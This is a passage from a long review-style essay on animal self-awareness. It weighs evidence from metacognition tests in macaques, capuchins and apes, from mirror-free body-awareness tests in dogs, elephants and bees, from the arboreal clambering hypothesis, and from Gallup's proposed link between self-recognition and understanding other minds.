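Researchers distinguish procedural from declarative metacognition. Procedural metacognition is monitoring and control through feelings, such as a feeling of knowing or of being unsure, and requires no concepts of mental states. Declarative metacognition is representing one's own knowledge and beliefs as knowledge and beliefs, as when a person thinks "I don't remember her name". Some researchers think it depends on the ability we use to attribute thoughts to others. The macaque results are good evidence of procedural metacognition but give little reason to think that macaques have the declarative kind.

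Procedural metacognition can reasonably be called a form of self-awareness. The monkey's feeling of doubt depends on the state of its own memory, and nobody else has access to it. DeGrazia counts pain and hunger as part of bodily self-awareness, and an animal can be hungry without thinking "I am hungry". It would be odd to count hunger but not doubt as self-awareness just because doubt concerns memory instead of the stomach.

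Declining a test shows that a monkey is unsure, but not that it knows it is unsure. The feeling can depend on the monkey's memory even if the monkey only finds the test hard and doesn't represent any fact about its memory. Similarly, a driver slows down in fog because the road is hard to see, and may never think about her eyesight. DeGrazia distinguishes having a state from being aware of having it, and the psychologist Josef Perner considers this distinction the biggest obstacle to detecting metacognition from behaviour.

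Some evidence suggests that the difference is empirical as well as philosophical. Miyamoto and colleagues note that people use a similar mechanism to predict the performance of others who are about as able as they are, or less able. Area 45a in macaques might likewise estimate how hard a task is for any monkey. If so, even the "own" in "own performance" would be part of the researchers' description but not of the monkey's estimate.

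Shea and Heyes, in *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness*, say Hampton's experiment suggests that at least one rhesus macaque can use its memory of its own memory state to predict success. They regard such experiments as a promising line of evidence that animals are conscious. They may be right, but a monkey could consciously feel unsure without being aware of itself as the one who is unsure.

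Uncertainty monitoring therefore seems to be self-awareness only in a thin sense. A monkey can consult only its own memory, so it never has to work out whose memory it is, but in front of a mirror it has to work out whose body it is seeing. An animal that lacked Boyle's thought "that's me" could pass every uncertainty test described so far and still fail to recognise its reflection. The macaques' results show that an animal can monitor its memory without recognising itself in a mirror, but they don't show that macaques understand their own minds without understanding that they have a body.

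In a richer test, researchers could let a macaque watch a companion do the same task and then bet its tokens on either its own next answer or the companion's. To bet well when the two monkeys differed in skill, and when its own memory had just been disrupted, the macaque would have to keep track of whose performance was whose.

### Capuchins and great apes

Capuchin monkeys do much worse than macaques on uncertainty tests. In one experiment, they had to classify boxes of dots as sparse or dense. They readily learned a third response for boxes of intermediate density, but rarely used a response that let them skip a difficult box, even when errors brought penalties. Capuchins may just be more willing to take risks. When researchers changed the rewards, the monkeys skipped more of the trials they were likely to fail, though still not many.

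In *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025) tested whether capuchins look for information when they need it. Nine capuchins chose among three cups, each with an upper and a lower compartment. Only one cup had food in both. When the cups were opaque, a monkey could stand up to see into the top or crouch to see into the bottom. The researchers filled some compartments in view and others behind a screen, so the monkey might be missing information about the top, the bottom, both or neither.

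The capuchins looked more often when the cups were opaque than when they were transparent, but they did not look up or down according to what they had missed. The same happened in an experiment with 16 capuchins and four cups, in which they could see which cups had lids by standing up and which held food by crouching. The monkeys chose the one open cup with food on 38 per cent of trials when they had looked in the right places and 34 per cent when they had not, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

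Jordan and colleagues suggest that capuchins can feel that something is missing without knowing what it is, which would be a basic form of procedural metacognition. However, looking in the right place barely helped the monkeys, so they may have had trouble using what they saw, and where they chose to look may be weak evidence of what they knew was missing. They had also always done the task with the cups in full view first, so the covered cups may have attracted more attention because they were new.

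Great apes have mostly taken a simpler test, which Call and Carpenter introduced in 2001. A researcher hides food in one of several tubes, either in view of the ape or behind a barrier, and the ape can bend down to look through the tubes before choosing. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas all look more often when they have not seen where the food was hidden, and so do rhesus macaques. Scientific American's *Monkeys Can Think about Thinking, Too* describes a version with semi-wild macaques, most of which went to the gap between two tubes before choosing.

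When researchers made looking harder, apes and Japanese macaques mainly cut unnecessary looks, while capuchins looked less whether they needed to or not. Chimpanzees and orangutans also look for tools they have not seen, so their searching is not only a way of foraging.

Response competition is still a problem in the tubes test, because an ape that knows where the food is may reach for it before it has any urge to look. If so, better food should make the ape reach sooner and look less. In the one study that tested this in apes, they looked more when the food was better, even when they had no need to. This counts against response competition, although the apes may have looked more because they enjoy looking at good food.

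Chimpanzees have passed a test that separates the two responses. After they answered a memory question on a computer, they had to walk to another place before they knew whether they were right in order to collect any food. They set off more often after correct answers. Orangutans and gorillas have also chosen a cup with one certain grape over a memory test for two grapes, but only one animal of each species did so when it had to decide before the test.

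Subias and colleagues find no significant differences between great ape species on these tests, although gorillas sometimes respond a little differently. Gorillas therefore seem to monitor their knowledge about as well as chimpanzees, yet they rarely recognise themselves in mirrors. Macaques perform like apes on uncertainty tests but respond to mirrors like capuchins. The evidence for gorillas is weaker than for macaques because it comes mainly from tests with tubes and cups. A betting test like the one macaques have passed would show whether gorillas can judge their own memories.

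## Tests of body awareness that use no mirror

If macaques fail mirror tests only because they don't understand mirrors, they and many other animals should do better on tests of body awareness without mirrors. Researchers have used three main designs. The animal must get off an object it is trying to move, judge whether it will fit through a gap, or work out which moving shape on a screen it controls. Dogs and macaques have both passed such tests. But in each design, an animal could also succeed through a simple mechanism that involves no body awareness, and the controls rule out some of these mechanisms much better than others.

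### Stepping off the mat

A toddler who is asked for the blanket she is sitting on has to realise that she is in the way. Children younger than about 18 to 24 months stay where they are and eventually give up. Children begin to solve such problems at about the same age as they begin to pass the mark test. In 2007 Moore and colleagues found that children who solved a similar task more efficiently also did better on the mark test, after allowing for age.

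In *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, Dale and Plotnik (2017) adapted the task for 12 female Asian elephants in Thailand. They tied a stick to a large rubber mat with a metre of rope. The elephant had to walk onto the mat, pick up the stick and hand it to a person in front of her, which she could not do while standing on the mat. In one control, the researchers untied the stick. In another, someone tugged the mat while the elephant passed flip-flops from one side to the other, to test whether the tugging alone would make her step off.

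Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle*, gave pet dogs a version of the test with a toy. They added a condition in which they hooked the toy to the ground at the edge of the mat. The toy was also stuck in this condition, but not because of the dog, and the dog could not see the difference.

| Condition | Elephants: average trials off the mat, out of 48 | Dogs: number that left the mat on the first trial |
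|---|---|---|
| Object tied to the mat | 42.3 | 27 of 32 |
| Object loose | 3.3 | 5 of 49 |
| Experimenter tugs the mat | 12.1 | 5 of 49 |
| Object fixed to the ground | not tested | 14 of 32 |

The elephants needed little practice. Six of the 12 succeeded on their first trial. In the first session, they got off the mat in an average of 9.5 out of 12 trials, compared with 2.25 when the stick was loose.

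However, an elephant could do this by following the rule "if something won't come when you pull it, move". Neither control tests that rule, because the loose stick and the flip-flops never resisted. Dale and Plotnik wanted to put a heavy weight on the mat in the elephant's place, but could not find an object heavy enough.

The hook in the ground provides a better control, although the researchers had to exclude six dogs that pulled the toy free. Dogs left the mat sooner and more often when the toy was tied to it than when the toy was tied to the hook, and they were more likely to still have the toy in their mouths. They seem to have got off the mat to bring the toy, whereas many of the dogs that left when it was tied to the hook had probably given up. A general habit of moving when stuck would not produce this difference.

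A more specific habit might explain why dogs step off the mat when they pull a toy tied to it. Pulling the toy lifts the mat under their paws. Dogs in the tugging control rarely left when somebody else moved the mat, so the feeling alone is rarely enough, but those dogs were sitting with nothing to fetch. Lenkei and colleagues argue that the dogs distinguished movements they had caused from those caused by somebody else. That may be right, but pet dogs have had plenty of chances to learn that a blanket comes free once they get off it.

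The dogs may also have left the mat by accident. The hooked toy could move only about five centimetres, while the mat bent, so a dog might have walked off the mat as it kept pulling. The researchers therefore timed the hind feet separately, since a dog could move those despite the toy's short range. Over all four trials, dogs took their hind feet off sooner when the toy was tied to the mat. The difference was not significant on the first trial, before the dogs could have learned anything from the task.

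These results are only suggestive by the standard Khvatov (2026) sets in *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation*. He counts a change of position as strong evidence if the animal makes it before obviously failing, and as suggestive evidence if the animal makes it after feeling resistance.

### Fitting through a gap

Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2019), in *That dog won't fit*, had someone call dogs through an adjustable opening in a wooden panel and timed how quickly they came. In the first experiment, 32 dogs learned that they could get through a tall opening, where they got a piece of sausage, but not through one a third as high. The researchers then set the opening to two-thirds of the tall one's height, which the dogs could still get through. The dogs approached it more slowly than the tall opening and faster than the low one. This doesn't require a sense of their own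 size, because they may have responded only to how much the opening looked like the one that led to sausage.

In the second experiment, the researchers shrank the opening from trial to trial until the dog did not go through, then enlarged it by one step. Of the 42 dogs, 19 did not try the too-small opening, but only six refused the larger one that came next. The dogs also approached the too-small opening more slowly than the one before it. Most of these sizes were new to them, so they could not have learned during the test which ones to avoid. But more than half of the dogs evidently tried an opening they could not get through.

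The third experiment compared dogs of different builds, which makes it the best test of whether they use their own size. Seventeen long-legged and 18 short-legged dogs went through a tall, narrow opening three times, and then the researchers turned it on its side. A dachshund hardly has to crouch to get through a low, wide opening, but a greyhound does. If dogs compare openings with their own bodies, the long-legged dogs should have slowed down more. Instead, both groups approached the turned opening more slowly, and the short-legged dogs were slower than the long-legged dogs. The researchers present this as evidence that dogs don't rely on past experience of openings, but it is equally hard to reconcile with the idea that they rely on their own size.

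Another simple rule is to take the largest opening. In 2010 Maeda and Fujita found that dogs preferred the larger of two doors when they could fit through both. To rule this out, Khvatov recommends pairing a small opening that the animal fits through with a larger one whose shape, for example, keeps it out. Researchers should also record which opening the animal first tries to enter, since it may approach several just to inspect them.

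Vanhooland and colleagues list snakes, rats, ferrets and crows among the animals that choose openings of the right size. Most of these studies, including *Hooded Crows (Corvus cornix) May Be Aware of Their Own Body Size* (2021), come from Khvatov and collaborators. As with the cleaner wrasse, replications by other laboratories would help.

Bumblebees adjust their flight precisely to the gaps they pass through. According to *Information Is Where You Find It*, the engineer Sridhar Ravi flew large and small bumblebees through gaps of various widths. As the gap narrowed, the bees turned and flew through it sideways, which helps because a bee's body is half as long as its wingspan. People similarly turn their shoulders when a gap is less than about 1.3 times their own width.

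*Optic flow based spatial vision in insects* describes how a bee may do this. The bee slows down in front of a narrow gap and moves from side to side. This makes the gap's edges sweep across its eyes, which provides information about distance and width. If the gap seems smaller than a critical size, the bee scans it further. The bee needs only a critical size that suits its body, which it could have without any picture of itself. Bees can also learn rules unrelated to their size. *Bees exhibit behavioural flexibility to learned visual cues* (2026) cites evidence that they can link a colour with a direction of movement and use it to get through a cluttered tunnel.

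Researchers can test whether an animal keeps track of its own size by changing that size. A person who puts on a backpack may have to relearn which gaps are wide enough. If an animal wearing something bulky avoided gaps it used to fit through, and did so before it first got stuck, a fixed minimum gap size could not explain its choice.

### Finding the cursor one controls

The third design tests for a sense of agency, the sense that one is causing a movement. In *Self-agency in rhesus monkeys*, Couchman (2012) trained monkeys and people to move a cursor with a joystick while a second cursor partly copied their movements. The four monkeys and 40 students then had to pick out the cursor they had been controlling, and both groups did so more often than expected by chance (University at Buffalo, *Rhesus Monkeys Have a Form of Self Awareness*, 2011).

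Because the second cursor partly matched the monkey's movements, the monkey could not succeed just by choosing whatever moved when its hand did. But it might have chosen correctly by noticing something odd about how the second cursor moved, without considering its own hand. For agency tests, Khvatov recommends a yoked control, in which an animal sees the same events but does not cause them. A monkey that only watched a recording of the two cursors should not be able to tell which one the joystick had controlled. If it could, its success with the joystick would be little evidence of agency.

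The monkeys probably did compare the cursors with their own movements. In a follow-up, which Couchman describes in Pacific Standard's *The Monkeys Know What's Up*, six monkeys faced several kinds of misleading cursor. They did best when the misleading cursor moved in the opposite direction to the one they controlled, which is the easiest mismatch to detect by comparing directions.

The usual explanation of how people do this is the comparator model, described in *Measuring embodiment*, a review of prosthetic limbs. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of the command to predict what the person will feel and see. If the prediction matches what happens, the person experiences the movement as their own. The comparison is unconscious, so a monkey might make it and choose the matching cursor without thinking about itself. If the comparison produces the sense of agency,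 as the model implies, no experimental control could separate the two.

Couchman credits the monkey with more, an implicit sense that "it is 'me'" who is acting. This seems reasonable, but the task only requires the monkey to find the cursor that moves in the direction it pushes.

Mitchell's account of why macaques fail with mirrors implies that they lack kinaesthetic-visual matching, yet Couchman's monkeys seem to have matched the felt movement of a hand to the seen movement of a cursor. Macaques can evidently learn some matches of this kind, at least after practice with a joystick. This fits the suggestion that the Shanghai monkeys only needed to learn how a mirror relates to their bodies. The evidence is not decisive, because matching a whole body, with its arms and face, may be much harder than matching the direction of a cursor.

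### A mirror made of smells

Dogs do not recognise themselves in mirrors, but they rely on smell far more than people do. In 2017 the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz published an "olfactory mirror" test. She let dogs sniff canisters that held their own urine, other dogs' urine, or their own urine with another smell added. The added smell was meant to work like the mark in a mirror test. The dogs spent longer sniffing other dogs' urine than their own, and longer sniffing their own when it had the added smell.

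Lenkei and colleagues object that dogs may sniff the altered urine for longer simply because it is new or more complex. They also note that the dogs do nothing to their own bodies, whereas a chimpanzee that sees a mark in the mirror touches its own face. A dog that recognised the smell as its own and noticed the change might be expected to sniff itself.

Researchers could deal with the first objection by adding the same smell to the urine of a dog that the subject knows well. If the subject took as much extra interest in that dog's altered urine as in its own, the interest would have nothing to do with recognizing itself. The second, more serious objection is that a dog must have smelled its own urine thousands of times and could treat it as familiar and dull without connecting it to itself. So far the test shows that dogs can tell their own smell from that of other dogs, which is much less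 than self-recognition.

### Using a body and being aware of it

| Animal | Test without a mirror | Record with mirrors |
|---|---|---|
| Asian elephant | Steps off the mat | Self-recognition reported in 2006 but not in 1989 |
| Dog | Steps off the mat; mixed evidence on gaps | Fails |
| Rat, hooded crow | Chooses a gap that fits | No sign of self-recognition |
| Bumblebee | Turns to fit through a gap | Apparently never tested |
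| Rhesus macaque | Finds the cursor it controls | Fails without training |

Neither dogs nor bumblebees are a clear case of body awareness without mirror self-recognition. Nobody seems to have given bumblebees a mark test, so they don't yet show a dissociation. For dogs, Lenkei and colleagues suggest that recognising one's body as an obstacle may exist independently of visual self-recognition, but they also suggest that dogs fail the mirror test because it depends on sight. If so, the failure shows at most that dogs lack an interest in how things look. Macaques are a better case because they see well and readily inspect marks that they can see directly.

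How surprising these results are depends on what the tests measure. Psychologists distinguish the body schema, the constantly updated information about posture, size and limbs that guides movement, from the body image, which is how one perceives or thinks of one's body. A tall man who ducks under a beam while talking uses his body schema, but he may not notice that he has ducked or think about his height.

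Every animal that moves needs something like a body schema. A bumblebee that misjudges a gap can damage its wings, and it would need to avoid this whether or not it was aware of itself. *Influence of agility training on body-size and object solidity perception*, a 2026 study of dogs, calls this level the "ecological self" and treats it as a basic form of self-awareness. Kobayashi and colleagues, however, consider the usual gap tests weak evidence of self-awareness, because no animal in them has turned to examine its own body, for example after failing to fit.

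Khvatov proposes an intermediate position, in which an animal shows minimal self-related awareness if it takes account of some fact about its body before acting, chooses according to how that fact relates to the obstacle, and can do the same with new obstacles. This standard is sensible because researchers can test it. But an animal with only a well-tuned body schema might also meet it, and Khvatov concedes that the boundary is unsettled.

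The mat test probably comes closest to testing bodily self-awareness, because the animal's body is an obstacle as well as what it acts with. The dogs' results are consistent with understanding this, but a habit learned from tugging at blankets could also explain them. A body schema is enough to explain the bumblebees' results. We should therefore expect many animals to fit themselves through gaps but fail mirror tests. These animals would be a problem for the convergence assumption only if fitting through a gap is a valid test of self-awareness.

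An animal that recognised its reflection but kept trying to squeeze through gaps that were too small would be much more surprising than the reverse. It would complete a double dissociation, but none of these studies found one. The species that recognise themselves in mirrors seem to manage their bodies well. Asian elephants step off the mat, chimpanzees keep their weight off the lid of a box, and cleaner wrasses that have passed the mark test back down from slightly larger rivals.

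## Climbing and the origin of a body concept

An animal can do a great deal with a body schema alone, so it is not obvious why any species would evolve an explicit concept of its own body. Povinelli and Cant (1995), in *Arboreal Clambering and the Evolution of Self-Conception*, argued that great apes evolved one because their ancestors were heavy, tree-living animals that had to take account of their own weight to avoid falling. If so, mirror self-recognition is a by-product of climbing, and it may show that an ape has a concept of its body but not that it has a concept of its mind.

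### Orangutans in the treetops

In 1989 and 1991 the psychologist Daniel Povinelli joined the anthropologist John Cant in the rainforest of northern Sumatra, where Cant was studying how monkeys, gibbons and orangutans move. Monkeys have complex social lives but fail the mark test, while orangutans live mostly alone and pass it. These results were hard to square with the view, held by many researchers, that complex social lives had driven the evolution of primate intelligence. *Sociality and self-awareness in animals*, which favours a social explanation, acknowledges that orangutans seem at first to contradict it.

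An adult male orangutan can weigh more than 80 kilograms, so branches bend a long way under him and a fall can kill him. Discover describes how an orangutan may hold a vine with one hand and a branch with the other, brace one foot against a trunk and reach for the next branch with the other foot. It can also rock its weight back and forth until its tree sways close enough to the next one. Cant noticed that orangutans often began a movement, stopped, then did something different. He called this slow, deliberate travel clambering, and contrasted it with the more automatic running, leaping and swinging of other primates.

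Povinelli was reading the psychologist Jean Piaget at the time. Piaget thought infants under about 18 months are not conscious of causing their own actions, and that they become conscious of it when they attempt more ambitious actions and some fail. Povinelli thought something similar could have happened in evolution if the apes' ancestors grew too heavy for their usual ways of climbing.

### The four steps of the argument

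The arboreal clambering hypothesis goes as follows:

1. A heavy ape cannot cross the gaps between trees with a fixed pattern of movement, because the branches bend or break under it.
2. It therefore has to plan movements that allow for the effect of its own weight.
3. This favoured apes that could explicitly represent their own bodies as causes. Such an ape could work out, for example, that a branch broke because of its weight.
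4. An ape with this representation can also recognise itself in a mirror, although its ancestors had no use for the ability.

To explain the last step, Povinelli notes that chimpanzees often sway or repeat a gesture while watching their reflection in a mirror. He thinks they are discovering that they control its movements. On his account, once a chimpanzee grasps that it causes everything the reflection does, it takes the reflection to be itself.

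A monkey can climb without a concept of its own body. Povinelli says a monkey jumps onto the end of a branch and simply holds on when the branch bends. Monkeys' ancestors were light, so they rarely fell and were rarely badly hurt when they did.

### Do heavy apes plan around their weight?

There is good evidence for the first step. Branches bend most at the edges of tree crowns, where an ape has to cross to the next tree. A field study of Sumatran orangutans, *Orangutans employ unique strategies to control branch flexibility* (2009), found that they do not move their limbs in a regular order on the most flexible supports. A regular gait could make the branch sway more and more. The orangutans also keep several limbs in contact with the supports for a long time.

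Using one's weight to cross a gap also saves energy. Thorpe, Crompton and Alexander (2007), in *Orangutans utilise compliant branches to lower the energetic cost of locomotion*, calculated that swaying a tree to reach the next support takes less than half the energy of jumping and about a tenth of the energy of climbing down, walking across and climbing up again. Natural selection could therefore have favoured skilful use of body weight even if falls were rare.

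But an orangutan might acquire the skill by practice instead of by reasoning about its weight. Chappell, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *The Ontogeny of Gap Crossing Behaviour in Bornean Orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus wurmbii)*, recorded 8,652 crossings by 12 wild orangutans, from a one-year-old to a fully grown male. They distinguished riding, in which the orangutan uses its weight to bend a support towards the next tree, from swaying, in which it rocks the support back and forth. Riding became more common with age. Swaying was rare at every age but peaked at four and five, when an orangutan is still small. Young orangutans also crossed wider gaps for their size. Those with forearms under 35 centimetres sometimes crossed gaps of 15 to 22 times their forearm length, while those with forearms over 40 centimetres never exceeded 12 times.

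The researchers suggest that the young animals were perfecting their technique as they played. The peak in swaying comes from only one four-year-old and one five-year-old, so it may be peculiar to them. If it is typical, though, orangutans learn the most demanding technique while they are light.

An orangutan that sways a tree to cross a gap often has to push the tree away from where the animal wants to go. In 1982 Suzanne Chevalier-Skolnikoff and colleagues took this as a sign that orangutans picture the gap before they cross it. They may be right, but a child on a swing also learns to lean back at the right moment without needing to think about her weight. A better argument for the second step is that an adult male orangutan weighs about ten times as much as an infant starting to climb alone. The way he learned to climb when he was small will no longer work, so he must adjust to his weight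 somehow. He could still do this gradually, through practice, as children adjust to longer legs.

The evidence on planning is mixed too. In *A novel test of planning ability*, Tecwyn, Thorpe and Chappell (2013) gave great apes a box in which they had to rotate a series of paddles to bring a reward within reach. The apes could plan one move at a time but not the whole sequence before they began. This barely weakens the hypothesis, because Cant's orangutans also seemed to decide what to do next in the middle of a crossing. But it makes the third step harder to defend, because an ape that plans one move at a time can test a branch, feel it give and shift its weight, and a body schema might be enough for that.

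The third step of the argument is the weakest. Field studies show how orangutans move, but they cannot show that an orangutan thinks of itself as the cause of a bending branch. Povinelli later became more doubtful about what researchers can learn about animals' thoughts. *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?* (Povinelli, 2020) asks how likely humans are to ever determine whether other animals engage in higher-order thinking.

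De Waal also objected, in the Discover article, that some South American spider monkeys climb in as complex and premeditated a way as orangutans do. If he is right, complex climbing is not enough to produce self-recognition, because spider monkeys respond to mirrors as other monkeys do. Povinelli and Cant could answer that spider monkeys are too light for their mistakes to matter much. The hypothesis would then depend more on weight than on climbing style.

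### Predictions about other primates

| Animal | Prediction | Results with mirrors |
|---|---|---|
| Orangutan | Recognises itself | Passes |
| Chimpanzee | Recognises itself, having inherited the ability | Many individuals pass |
| Gorilla | Has partly lost the ability by living on the ground | Passes rarely, if at all |
| Gibbon | Does not recognise itself | Adults fail; two young siamangs reportedly passed |
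| Monkey | Does not recognise itself | Fails without training |

These predictions mostly fit the evidence, but Povinelli and Cant knew most of the results when they made them. The suggestion about gorillas in particular looks like a way to accommodate a result that did not fit. Chimpanzees also travel mostly on the ground, yet they have kept the ability.

Gorillas, too, seem to face the problem of moving a heavy body on thin branches. King, Chappell and colleagues followed seven gorillas in Gabon for a year (*The locomotor ecology of wild western lowland gorillas*, 2025). The silverback, the group's dominant male, weighed about 170 kilograms, roughly twice as much as a large male orangutan. The gorillas fed and travelled high in the canopy and often moved on small supports. Crossing gaps made up 7 per cent of their movement in the trees, and in just over a quarter of these crossings they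 rode or swayed a support. The gorillas in most mirror tests belong to the same subspecies.

Swaying trees, however, accounted for only 0.2 per cent of the gorillas' movement in the canopy. They often steadied themselves by walking upright while holding on to several small branches, and a gorilla can also climb down and walk to the next tree. So gorillas may need to plan around their weight less often than their ancestors did, but they still need to. The study makes it harder to explain a complete loss of this ability by life on the ground, though a partial loss remains possible.

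### The dispute over gibbons

Gibbons provide a better test because they are apes but weigh far less than orangutans. In 2009 Thomas Suddendorf and Emma Collier-Baker reported that gibbons did not use a mirror to find marks on their heads. The same gibbons eagerly removed marks from their limbs and from the mirror's surface, so they were interested in the marks. The researchers concluded that self-recognition evolved in the ancestor of the great apes, after the gibbon line split off about 18 million years ago. This is what Povinelli and Cant would expect.

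Heschl and Fuchsbichler (2009), in *Siamangs (Hylobates syndactylus) Recognize their Mirror Image*, disagree. They studied a pair of siamangs, the largest kind of gibbon, at an Austrian zoo. Both failed a mark test that used white chocolate cream. The researchers then left a mirror in the cage and watched for two hours a day over 90 days. They recorded 12 instances of self-recognition, which they defined as a siamang handling its own face for at least three seconds while looking steadily at its reflection.

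That is not much in about 180 hours, and the researchers did not measure how often the siamangs touched their faces without a mirror. A siamang that mistakes its reflection for another siamang could also scratch its nose while watching it. The study reports perfect agreement between its two observers, but it counted only the cases on which both agreed.

Months later, the researchers put red marks on the noses of both adults and their 18-month-old offspring. The adults again ignored the marks. The young siamang noticed its mother's mark, looked in the mirror and began to remove its own. But it may have checked its own nose because it had just seen the mark on its mother's.

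The most convincing result from a gibbon comes from Fadoro, a hand-reared siamang of the same age, tested in 1980. *Observations on the behavior of gibbons in the presence of mirrors* (Ujhelyi, Merker, Buk and colleagues, 2000) reports that he did not touch his head in 15 minutes without a mirror, in 15 minutes with one, or in 10 minutes after someone had secretly marked his forehead and taken the mirror away. When the mirror came back, he glanced at it, stopped moving for a few seconds, wiped off most of the mark and looked at his hand. This test had better controls than many of those gorillas are reported to have passed, but it was one test of one animal.

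Heschl and Fuchsbichler think that upright movement, rather than body weight, led to self-awareness in apes. Gibbons hang and swing with their bodies upright, which lets them see and control more of themselves than a monkey on all fours can. The researchers argue that this prepared apes for kinaesthetic-visual matching. They point out that infants walk before they recognise themselves, but infants also learn to do many other things before they are two. Spider monkeys hang from branches too, yet they fail mirror tests. The researchers suggest that a grasping tail stopped these monkeys from climbing fully upright, but this explanation looks at least as ad hoc as Povinelli's for gorillas.

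If more gibbons passed tests like Fadoro's, the clambering hypothesis would be much harder to defend, because a siamang weighs only 10 to 15 kilograms. At present the evidence favours Suddendorf and Collier-Baker. Both reported passes came from siamangs about 18 months old, so researchers should test more animals of that age.

### A concept of the body

In the 1990s Povinelli thought that chimpanzees might know some of their own mental states, such as what they want or are attending to, without understanding that others have minds. In *Bodily Origins of Self*, a 2004 chapter, Barth, Povinelli and Cant propose a version of the hypothesis that attributes less self-knowledge to chimpanzees. They argue that mirror self-recognition shows a concept of the body, not of the mind. On their account, a chimpanzee that passes the mirror test has an explicit idea of what its body is doing and sees that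 the figure in the mirror matches it. Gallup, by contrast, holds that self-recognition shows a mind able to reflect on itself.

The bodily reading fits both Mitchell's account and the secondary-representation account, and adds a possible reason why the necessary representation evolved. The reading could be right even if the climbing explanation is wrong, since an explicit idea of the body might have evolved for another reason.

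Children begin to recognise themselves at about the age when they begin to realise that their bodies can be in the way, which gives the idea some support. Vanhooland and colleagues note that children also begin to understand their own size at this age, though this may be a distinct ability. However, children are learning many other things then, including what other people want and attend to, so the timing does not show that self-recognition depends only on the body.

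Gorillas are more of a problem for the climbing hypothesis. If they have partly lost an explicit idea of their bodies, they should do worse than chimpanzees when they have to allow for their own weight. But at Arnhem they did just as well at keeping their weight off the lid of a box they had to open. Povinelli could reply that a body schema is enough for this task. But then it might also be enough to cross a gap between trees, and the apes' ancestors would not have needed an explicit idea of the body.

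### Elephants, dolphins, magpies and fish

In the 1990s, Povinelli replied to sceptics that only humans and great apes recognised themselves in mirrors, and that no other proposal explained why. Researchers have since reported that dolphins (2001), an elephant (2006), magpies (2008) and cleaner wrasses (2019) passed the mirror test. An elephant is heavy and might need to know how its weight affects things around it, but it does not climb trees. Water supports a dolphin's weight, and a magpie can fly if a branch gives way. The cleaner wrasse is a small fish whose way of life has little in common with a climbing ape's.

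If even one of these results is sound, climbing with a heavy body is not the only way to evolve the ability to pass a mirror test. Povinelli and Cant's hypothesis could still be true, because it covers only the ancestor of the great apes. Other animals could have evolved the ability separately and for different reasons, as birds and bats did with wings. A cleaner wrasse may also pass through a narrower mechanism, such as a link between the sight of its own face and the urge to scrape off a parasite.

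But the other species do remove Povinelli's best argument. If self-recognition can evolve in animals that are not heavy-bodied climbers, the apes' ancestors might have acquired it in another way. The trained macaques in Shanghai are a bigger problem for the climbing hypothesis because macaques are much more closely related to apes. After a few weeks of practice with spots of light, they learned to use mirrors as chimpanzees do. If they really recognised themselves, monkeys already have most of what the ability requires, and climbing would explain at most why apes need no training.

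On this hypothesis, self-recognition appeared only once among primates, in an ancestor that was heavier than a monkey but probably also had a larger brain and a longer childhood. Any of these traits could have been the cause, and more tests on primates cannot separate them. Researchers need to test heavy climbers from other groups of mammals. Sun bears, which climb tall trees for fruit and honey, would be a good place to start.

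## Does recognising oneself go with understanding others?

Gallup argues that an animal aware of its own mind can use it as a guide to what others see, want and know, so self-recognition and an understanding of other minds should occur in the same species. If great apes recognise themselves only because their ancestors were heavy climbers, however, we have no reason to expect them to be especially good at understanding other minds. Results from chimpanzees fit Gallup's prediction fairly well, but ravens seem to keep track of what others can see even though they fail the mark test.

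### Two claims in one hypothesis

Gallup proposed the link in 1982 and restated it in *The Reflective Mind* (1992). He thinks mirrors can reveal that a species has a self-concept, and that such a species should be able to infer other animals' mental states from knowledge of its own. Gallup and colleagues give the example of seeing someone carry a large box towards a door. You might hold the door open because, having been in that position yourself, you can infer that she means to leave and has no free hand.

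The hypothesis is that animals that recognise themselves can attribute mental states to others, and that animals that don't recognise themselves cannot. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

An animal that recognised itself but did not understand others would count against the first claim, though not decisively. Gallup says that an animal that recognises itself is in a position to use its own experience to understand others, but it might not do so in a particular test. Cleaner wrasses could be an example, but tests of whether they understand what a partner sees have given mixed results.

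Gallup and colleagues' second, stricter claim is that species that fail the mirror test should show no deliberate deception, gratitude or sympathy, because they can't take account of what others know, want or intend. One species that clearly understood others but could not recognise itself would refute the claim, unless its failure on the test was a false negative.

Gallup and colleagues support the hypothesis partly with evidence from children. In a 1982 study, toddlers who recognised themselves were more likely to help or comfort their mothers when the mothers pretended to be upset. They also point out that as many as 30 per cent of autistic children never recognise themselves, and that autistic children have difficulty inferring what other people are thinking. But that means at least 70 per cent do recognise themselves. If many of those children also have difficulty inferring other people's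 thoughts, recognising oneself is not enough for understanding others.

The early evidence from animals came from comparing species. In experiments around 1990, chimpanzees distinguished between people who had witnessed an event and people who had not, while rhesus monkeys seemed unable to. This is what Gallup would predict, but chimpanzees differ from monkeys in so many ways that the contrast is only weak evidence for a link with self-recognition in particular.

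### Comparing chimpanzees with one another

Many chimpanzees show no sign of self-recognition, so researchers can look for the link within a single species. Krachun and colleagues gave chimpanzees a mark test and various social tests. Those that showed evidence of recognising themselves did significantly better on the social tests overall.

The results were weaker for perspective-taking, which matters most to Gallup's hypothesis. The groups of chimpanzees did not differ reliably on either of the two perspective-taking tests. Scores correlated with self-recognition on the back-turned test but not on the over-the-shoulder test. The sample for the over-the-shoulder test was small, and the researchers calculated that they had only about an 11 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of the size they found, so its result is weak evidence either way.

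Suddendorf offers the main rival explanation, which is that recognising oneself and understanding others both require an animal to hold two models of a situation at once. Chimpanzees that are good at one should then be good at the other, even if neither ability depends on the other. Krachun and colleagues think their results as a whole fit Gallup's hypothesis better.

Self-recognition and social understanding could also go together because some chimpanzees are cleverer than others, or more interested in people. Pope, Russell and Hopkins (2015), in *The association between imitation recognition and socio-communicative competencies in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, provide some evidence against the cleverness explanation. They tested whether 49 chimpanzees noticed when a person was imitating them, which resembles noticing that a reflection moves when one does. The chimpanzees that consistently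 noticed did better on social tasks but not on physical ones, whereas general cleverness should have helped with both. Interest in people remains a good explanation, because a chimpanzee that ignores people will neither notice being copied nor do well on tests that involve them.

### The goggles test

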